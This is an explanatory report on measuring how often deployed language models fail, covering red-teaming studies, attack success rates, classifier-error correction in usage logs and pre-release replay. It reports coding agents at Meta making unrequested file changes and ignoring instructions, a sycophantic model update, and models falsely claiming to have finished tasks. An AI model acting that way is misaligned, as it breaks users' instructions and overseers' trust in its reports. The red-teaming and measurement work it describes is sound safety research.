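- It had lowered the default amount of reasoning.
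- A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- A new instruction to keep replies short had made Claude worse at coding.

At first, neither the evaluations nor Anthropic's own use of the product reproduced these problems. Some staff were using a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Staff who work with Claude Code every day are expert users by almost any standard, but those on the test version couldn't notice a fault that it didn't have. Initial tests of the instruction about length showed no problem, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

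Like voluntary reports of drug side effects, complaints can signal a problem but can't provide a failure rate. Anthropic also found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

### How red teaming works

Companies also run red-teaming exercises to find faults before users do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six such exercises and found three types of team. Some companies recruited crowds online or at events, who typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Others chose specialists in fields such as health care, law and national security, who generally had more time and freedom to explore. Some used language models to attack the model being tested.

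The type of team affects what it finds. Testers with half an hour tend to look for failures that are easy to produce, so they may miss more complicated ones. Specialists can investigate a risk in more depth, but whoever selects them influences which risks they examine.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents an early exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They chose their own topics and tried to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. They then rated their own success from 0 to 4.

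The group was not representative of the US population. Of the 115 people who completed a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white, ten as Black and one as Hispanic. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. Nobody was under 25, and only two people were 65 or older.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the data are heavily clustered, as usage records are when most come from a few users. Some people were also much better at attacking the models than others, but accounting for the clustering and the differences in skill didn't significantly change the main results. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with different words.

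On average, participants said they had succeeded about 35% of the time. This average combined results from 12 versions that differed in size and safety measures, so it was not the failure rate of any one model. One version received 46% of all attacks because Anthropic needed those conversations as training data. Participants also had two chances per turn to get a harmful reply.

Whether an attack had succeeded was also partly a matter of opinion. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again. On a yes-or-no scale, agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.49 among the reviewers and the original participant, and 0.55 among the reviewers alone.

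The comparison between versions is more informative, since participants didn't know which one they were attacking. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no clear trend. All the models tested were far weaker than current ones, so the study is now useful mainly for its method. It also shows that a large crowd can miss entire categories of failure. No participant asked for harmful computer code, even though the models had been trained on code, and Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that do not appear in the crowd's data.

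### Why attack success is not a failure rate

Most red-teaming studies report an attack success rate, and many now use software to decide which attacks succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

Wan and colleagues then used eight automated scoring methods on the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, two older open models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the model and the method. One researcher also labelled every reply by hand and found similar success rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

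| Scored by | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The two classifiers lead to opposite conclusions about which model is safer. OpenAI's classifier gave Llama 3 a high rate largely because it flagged refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave it a low rate mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that the researcher counted as harmful. The researcher's labels are only one person's judgment, but they show where each classifier went wrong.

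All eight methods agreed on 928 of the replies (89%), but most of these were obviously harmless. Of the 48 replies that the researcher considered harmful, 39 were among the other 112.

Even with perfect scoring, the result depends on how many tries an attacker gets. An attack success rate usually means the share of harmful requests that eventually succeed, not the share of individual attempts. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is

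1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

This number of tries comes from a real study, described in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a competing one, but it had generated 392 replies per request for its own method and scored only one for the other.

Repeating the same request many times can make it look as if a sophisticated attack had worked. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a version of Llama 2 and drew 50 replies to each, using a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study that scored one reply per request, with different settings and a different judge, had reported 31%. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, so answering them was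 not a failure.

To estimate how much attacks add to the failure rate in deployment, you need to know how often real users attempt them as well as how often they succeed. If 35% of attacks succeed, they add 0.35 percentage points to the failure rate per conversation when one conversation in 100 contains an attack, but only 0.0035 points when one in 10,000 does. Red teaming can't measure this share, because red teamers attack the model in every conversation. Challenging prompts of any kind predict production rates poorly (see the later discussion of replayed conversations).

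### Recruiting testers by language and group

A tester may overlook an offensive remark in a language or culture they don't know well. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran a public red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. More than 350 participants across nine countries tested four models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA said no single organisation could cover so many languages and cultures.

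Nearly 70% of the bias incidents occurred in regional languages, and 86.1% took only a single prompt, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. These are shares of the incidents found, not failure rates. If 70% of the prompts were also in regional languages, the models failed equally often in English. If only half of the prompts were, the models failed about 2.3 times as often in regional languages as in English. Most of the failures found didn't require a long or elaborate attack, so ordinary users could plausibly encounter them, but the 86.1% doesn't mean that a single prompt usually produces bias.

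IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a follow-up with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. The follow-up tested whether AI apps leaked data, so comparing its results with those from 2024 wouldn't show whether cultural bias had become less common.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google and Google DeepMind, introduced a more controlled way to involve different groups. It collected 8,360 conversations from 225 testers, who followed generated instructions rather than deciding for themselves what to try. Each instruction randomly combined a safety rule to break, a level of aggressiveness, a type of use and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. This prevented testers from all looking for the same easy failures.

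The researchers tried to assign half of the attacks on each demographic group to testers from that group and half to other people. Two raters, normally from the targeted group, then judged each conversation. If they strongly disagreed, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. The researchers also collected ratings from people outside the group for comparison.

Matching people to the targeted group affected the ratings but had no clear effect on the attacks. Raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testers whose attacks targeted their own group were not significantly more successful than other testers. On this evidence, a company with few people from a particular group should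 give priority to having them judge replies rather than write attacks.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared what red teams try with what bothers real users. They took samples of conversations from three red-teaming exercises (STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a 2023 event at the hacker conference DEF CON) and a sample of real conversations in which users had flagged a bad reply, then sorted them all by topic. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the DEF CON event the largest exercise of its kind up to then. The table shows the share of each sample that fell under four of the 20 topics.

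| Topic | Anthropic 2022 | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |

Advice was the most common topic among the flagged conversations, but the red teams rarely tested it, partly because STAR's testers couldn't upload files and were told to focus on certain harms. Users' flags are not a fair sample of failures either, because people flag only what they notice. But if a red team spends 1% of its effort on advice, its success rate is almost no evidence of how often the model gives bad advice.

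### The charge of security theatre

Red teaming has become prominent in public policy despite these limits. Feffer and colleagues report that a US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. They argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

Feffer and colleagues mainly object that the term "red teaming" covers too many different activities. The six exercises they examined had different goals, teams and resources, and no common standard for what the organisers had to publish. Only three led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. All six found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers often have no power to block one.

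The release of every model is weaker evidence against red teaming than it seems. A company may find a fault and fix it before release, which is what red teaming is supposed to achieve. But outsiders often couldn't tell whether this had happened, because companies gave few details of their fixes. Companies could answer this part of the criticism by disclosing more about those fixes, without changing the testing.

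Defenders of red teaming accept some of the criticism. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), members of Microsoft's red team call scepticism about current practice healthy and respond with case studies from their own work. They argue that red teaming should imitate real attacks on a complete product, which tests of a model alone can't do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* agrees that the method is only a small part of what AI safety requires, and criticises current efforts for focusing too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models.

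Chouldechova and colleagues defend red teaming as an "existence proof" that doesn't depend on success rates, since one well-documented harmful reply is enough to show that a model can produce it. Feffer and colleagues found that, in every case they examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism is therefore stronger against companies that treat a completed exercise as evidence of overall safety than against using red teams to discover new problems.

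### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A model may still fail once millions of people use it, even if a red team finds no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a much smaller test. The method estimates how close each query came to producing a failure, instead of recording only whether it produced one.

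The same query can produce different replies, so each query has a probability p of producing a failure. A query that looks safe after ten tries might still fail once in 100,000 tries. The method measures p for every query in a test and uses the riskiest ones to predict how high p will be for the riskiest queries in a much larger set.

The first step is to convert each probability into a score that increases with p:

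ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, implies that for many kinds of data the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries have very high scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

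ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back into a probability gives

−ln pₙ = C · n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks and pₙ rises towards 1, so the more queries a model receives, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have at least a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of failing, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. These invented numbers give two points, which are enough to draw the line here. Along that line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two-thirds.

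| Riskiest query in | Chance that one reply fails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Drawing one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have revealed no failures. But the forecast suggests that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would fail about once in every 60 replies.

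The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries receives one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure gets closer to 1 as use grows, even if the average probability of failure stays the same, so it is not a failure rate. It may matter more than the rate when a single failure would be a disaster. To estimate the rate, you would average p, the probability of failure on each query, over all queries.

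Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. To save computing time, in most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of every possible harmful answer.

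Forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

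A smaller experiment came closer to real use by generating many replies and checking whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although the answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

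None of these tests came close to the scale of a major chatbot. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also relies on only the ten highest scores, so the result can change noticeably depending on which queries happen to be in the test.

The most important assumption is that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. A forecast based on a red team's queries predicts what would happen if that team kept writing similar attacks. If the queries come from an expert's own history, the forecast applies to that expert's future requests, which may look nothing like the riskiest query from a teenager in distress.

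Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small public trial. This would add subjects and wording from other users, but attackers change their methods in response to a new model, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

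## Counting failures in usage logs

Usage logs contain what users asked in their own words, rather than test queries written by red teams or experts, so they are the most direct evidence of how often a model fails in deployment. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so analysts draw a sample and have a classifier label it. When failures are rare, the classifier's mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures.

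### The steps of a log study

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot recommends a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine.

1. Choose the log. It should cover the products, plans and languages that the estimate is meant to describe. Write down which users it leaves out.

2. Set the unit. A conversation is a sensible unit here, because one wrong dose is enough to do harm. A rate per user requires linking all of each person's conversations, which is harder to do privately.

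3. Draw a random sample. Conversations that users rated or complained about won't do. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 contains only about ten failures, so rare failures need much larger samples.

4. Write the definition before seeing any results, with examples of borderline cases. Include an explicit option for "no failure". In Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company warns that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small.

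5. Have the classifier label every conversation in the sample.

6. Check the classifier against people. Reviewers who know the subject label some of the conversations without seeing the classifier's answers. This gives the classifier's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of failure-free conversations it leaves unflagged).

7. Correct the flagged rate for the classifier's errors.

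8. Report an interval that allows for chance in both the sample and the human check. If some users contributed many conversations, resample whole users when calculating it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same approach for reviews of scientific papers. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times and drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time.

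### How Clio summarises conversations that staff don't read

A company can't define a failure it hasn't thought of, and searching for new kinds by hand would mean reading private conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to get around this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user brought. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
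2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. Another model gives each group a title and a short description, again without private information.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still contains private details.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse.

In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio matched 94% to the right category. Reading by machine is also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations in 2024.

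Clio is good at finding types of failure but poor at measuring how often they occur. In the Clio paper's appendix, Anthropic advises against using the size of a group to estimate how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group even though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Clio also tends to describe conversations as more harmful than they are. For example, it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic tested how accurately Clio identifies topics, so the published figures don't apply when Clio judges how Claude behaved.

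Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using Clio's groups to understand what each category contains. An analyst might learn from Clio that people ask about children's doses, write a definition of a wrong dose, and count the matches in a new random sample.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a wrong dose, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In a sample of a million conversations, the expected results are:

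| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No wrong dose | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.59% of conversations, almost six times the true failure rate, and only 15% of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags just one in 200 harmless conversations, but these outnumber failures 999 to 1.

The flagged rate combines correct and false flags:

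flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

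The correction works perfectly here because we know the specificity exactly, but a company has to estimate it. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 conversations that contain no wrong dose. The classifier falsely flags five of them on average, but the number could easily be four or six by chance.

| False flags among 1,000 harmless conversations | Estimated specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
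| 0 | 100% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.43% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 99.4% | below zero |

If the check had found one fewer false flag, the estimate would double, and one more would make it negative, which is impossible for a failure rate. A check of this size would produce a negative estimate 38% of the time. Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate much less. If the company believed the sensitivity was 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.11%.

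*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for errors in both the sample and the human check. With five false flags in the check, the interval runs from zero to roughly 0.5%, even with a sample of a million conversations. To narrow it to about 0.05 percentage points either side, people would have to label around 95,000 harmless conversations. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten human-labelled examples each of failures and harmless conversations, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. When failures are rare, that means labelling mostly harmless conversations.

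It is usually cheaper to have people read the conversations that the classifier flagged. The share of flags that are right is called precision, and

true rate = flagged rate × precision / sensitivity

If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations and confirm 153, precision is 15.3%, and the formula again gives 0.1%. If they measured sensitivity on 100 known failures, the interval is about 0.08% to 0.12%. Reading these 1,100 conversations gives a far narrower interval than reading 1,000 harmless ones.

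The weak point is the source of the 100 known failures. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about that many, but nobody will read them all. Companies may instead use complaints or invented examples, which are probably easier to recognise than unreported failures. If the classifier catches 90% of those examples but only 60% of the real failures, the true rate is about 50% higher than the estimate.

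For common failures, the correction matters much less. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched for security weaknesses in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. Correcting for the classifier's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% gives a rate of 26.5%. The classifier was less accurate than the one in the invented example, but it missed about as many insecure skills as it flagged by mistake, so the errors nearly cancelled.

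If a classifier never flags anything, no correction can recover the true failure rate from its results. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. If the check's sensitivity is zero and it makes no false flags, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero.

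The model behind that check had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations. But its scoring sheet had no heading for errors in the shopping cart or in order confirmation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about such errors under "brand voice". In any case, the pass-or-fail decision depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the scores. An analyst should therefore run some known failures through the whole system and check whether the final count includes them before trusting a low flagged rate.

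The classifier's error rates may also change when the model does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing an old human check assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on the new model's answers. If a new model's mistakes are better written, the classifier may miss more of them, and the failure rate will seem to have fallen.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

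OpenAI's October 2025 estimates show how much these errors matter. Platformer applied the estimated rates to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and calculated that 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of users), 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%), and 1.2 million showed signs of heightened emotional attachment (0.15%). The groups overlap, so the three figures can't be added together.

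OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. It explained that it has to accept some false flags to catch a useful share of real cases. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

But OpenAI's announcement did not include the system's sensitivity, specificity or an uncertainty interval, or explain whether OpenAI had corrected the percentages for such errors. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users flagged, and the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, then 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points would be false flags, and about 400,000 of the 560,000 people would have shown no such signs. The system may also have missed people whose messages gave little indication of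 their condition, so the true number could instead be higher than the estimate.

False flags add up when a study counts users rather than messages. Someone who sends 100 messages a week gives the classifier 100 chances to make a mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 200,000, and a single flag is enough to count the person, it will wrongly flag about one such user in 2,000 each week.

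To get a failure rate from figures like these, you would multiply the share of messages that show distress by the share of those messages that get a poor reply. OpenAI published how much the second share had fallen since the August 2025 version of GPT-5, but not the share itself. The table compares this fall in real traffic with the fall on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Subject | Poor replies on hard tests, old and new model | Fall on hard tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
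|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

On two of the three subjects, the hard tests made the improvement look considerably larger than it was in real use. A company with only the test results would have expected about a third of the poor replies on psychosis estimated from the logs. The log estimates depend on a classifier that makes errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

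OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any since. Multiplying the 2025 percentages by today's 1.2 billion users would mean assuming that ChatGPT's users and the way they use it haven't changed.

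### Misbehaviour by coding agents at Meta

Failures are much more common in agent runs, at least under a broad definition. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that thousands of Meta's developers use in their code editor. They randomly sampled 42,920 runs from five weeks and used classifiers to check them for four kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | What counts | Share of runs |
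|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | Ignoring a constraint or feedback, leaving out details, or doing more than the user asked | 15.95% |
| Tool-call failures | Repeatedly using a tool with wrong or missing inputs, or ignoring its errors | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | Editing files or content outside the request | 6.62% |
| Loops | Repeating actions with little progress, such as making the same call three times in a row | 5.21% |
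| Any of these | | 29.2% |

The four rates add up to more than 29.2% because some runs misbehaved in several ways. (The published percentages are based on 42,807 runs, which makes almost no difference.)

An agent might call a tool wrongly several times, then find another way and finish the job, so the 29% is not the share of tasks that the agents failed to complete. Writing an over-long explanation and touching a file that the agent was told to leave alone can both count as not following instructions, but developers would probably care much more about the second.

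The list of misbehaviours came from hundreds of runs that developers had marked with "Dislike". This was a sensible way to find problems that matter to users, but it favours problems that users notice. If an agent introduced a security flaw and the developer, not noticing it, was pleased with the result, the four categories might not cover it. A study can therefore leave out failures that users don't notice before the classifier labels any runs.

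Nanda and colleagues required their classifiers to have a precision of at least 80%, but they reported no sensitivity and did not correct the rates. If precision was exactly 80%, about 23% of all runs were correctly flagged. The true rate would then be 26% if sensitivity was 90%, or 39% if sensitivity was 60%.

Precision also depends on how common failures are in the runs used to measure it. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 89% when half of the runs contain a failure, but only 59% when 15% do. So if a company measures precision on runs that users disliked, it can't assume the same precision in ordinary traffic.

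The study also tested a system that detects misbehaviour during a run and sends the agent a hint. According to an AI judge, agents recovered in 91% of the runs that received one hint. Some would have recovered without help, so that figure overstates the benefit. Two other results show a much smaller improvement. When only some runs received hints, the classifier found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks with hints and 18.6% without, a reduction of about a fifth. In a separate 15-day trial, developers had to step in 4.2% less often.

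Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs compared with 18.7%), but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% compared with 2.2%). Developers may have given the two models different work, so the model may not explain all of either difference. All the runs come from one company with its own tools and code, so 29% is a poor guess for coding agents elsewhere.

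### What logs leave out

Some users never appear in the logs that researchers study. In its 2026 studies with outside researchers, Anthropic left out all business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and everyone using Claude through its programming interface. It included Claude Code users only if they had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. People with the most sensitive problems may be the least willing to agree to this. In the invented three-topic example, if half the personal conversations were missing from the log, the measured rate of severe failures would drop from 0.065% to 0.042%.

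Harm often happens after the conversation ends. A log can show that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose, but usually not whether anyone took it. The disempowerment study described earlier probably missed some actual harm for this reason. To estimate harm, researchers would need to follow up with users or find another source, such as medical records.

A classifier may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Nanda and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as their classifier, and at least some of the agents ran on newer Claude models. If a chatbot and its classifier have both learned the same wrong dose for a drug, the classifier will mark the answer correct. A classifier from another company may help, but models trained on similar text can share errors too. Human reviewers can measure how often this happens only if they look up the dose.

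Finally, people who stop using a model stop adding to its log. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them leave after two conversations, and the model fails in 30% of their conversations. The other half stay for 50 conversations, and the model fails in 5% of theirs. The log then contains 2,600 conversations, of which 155, or 6%, include a failure. This is the correct rate per conversation, but it gives each person who stayed 25 times as much weight as each person who left. Among first conversations, the failure rate is 17.5%. Analysts can calculate this rate if they know when each user signed up.

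### Public logs, company logs and who may read them

Outside researchers can read public logs, but the people who contribute to them are unusual. WildChat attracted people willing to share their conversations in exchange for free access. ShareChat collects conversations that people made public through sharing links, so it probably favours those that seemed impressive, funny or alarming enough to show someone else.

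Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude.ai conversations with two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Programming made up 15 to 25% of conversations in each of the three, but WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more conversations in which people were testing what a model could do. A failure rate that is accurate for either collection may therefore be a poor estimate for a commercial chatbot.

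Company logs cover far more ordinary use, but outsiders can rarely study them. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that would help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say in their conclusions. It believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

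The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model. Before sharing the data, it removed or edited groups covering 3 to 4% of the conversations in each study, mainly to hide how people had got around its safeguards.

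These studies were independent in their questions and conclusions, but the researchers could not do the sixth step of a log study, the human check, on Claude's real traffic, so they could not measure the classifier's specificity there. This rules out a reliable estimate for a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, though it matters little for findings about common behaviour, such as who sets the direction of the work.

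Letting more people read the conversations would solve this problem but reduce users' privacy. Even summaries can leak private information, as *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed using invented medical chats on a local copy of Clio. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results of the three studies and failed, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that this audit did not rule out such leaks.

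Some company staff read users' messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a very small team reviews ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing material. Companies also sometimes share limited findings. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an outside evaluator, anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which Transluce used to make its simulated conversations more realistic.

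A company could make its failure rates much easier to check without releasing any conversations. It could have a few independent reviewers label a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. It could then publish its definition of failure, the share of conversations its classifier flagged, and the numbers of correct flags, false flags and missed failures in the sample. Anyone could use these figures to calculate the corrected failure rate and its uncertainty interval.

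## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A company can count a new model's failures in usage logs only after users have encountered them. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. Before a release, a company has logs only for the old model, and assuming the same failure rates for the new model would miss anything it does worse.

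Replay avoids this problem by having the new model answer messages that real users sent to the old one. In the earlier formula for the failure rate in deployment, the shares of use (w) then come from real users and the failure rates (r) from the new model.

### How a replay works

OpenAI calls its version of replay deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

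1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the result is a rate per message.

2. Remove account identifiers and personal details. Software does this automatically, and it can cause errors of its own. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, the company suspected that this step had made some answers look fabricated when they weren't.

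3. Keep the conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.

4. Have the new model answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

5. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet, and add any to the list.

6. Have a grading model check every reply for each kind of failure on the list. If 70 of 200,000 replies contain a certain failure, the forecast is 35 per 100,000.

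7. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. The forecast therefore doesn't cover conversations in which someone uploads a contract or uses a temporary chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom.

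### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

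Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved their software and registered a second set on 20 April 2026, which the results below use. The model was already public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, so they couldn't have fitted the second set to them.

A company may only want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested replay on this question against OpenAI's challenging prompts, the deliberately difficult test conversations that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. These prompts cover only disallowed content. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them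 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

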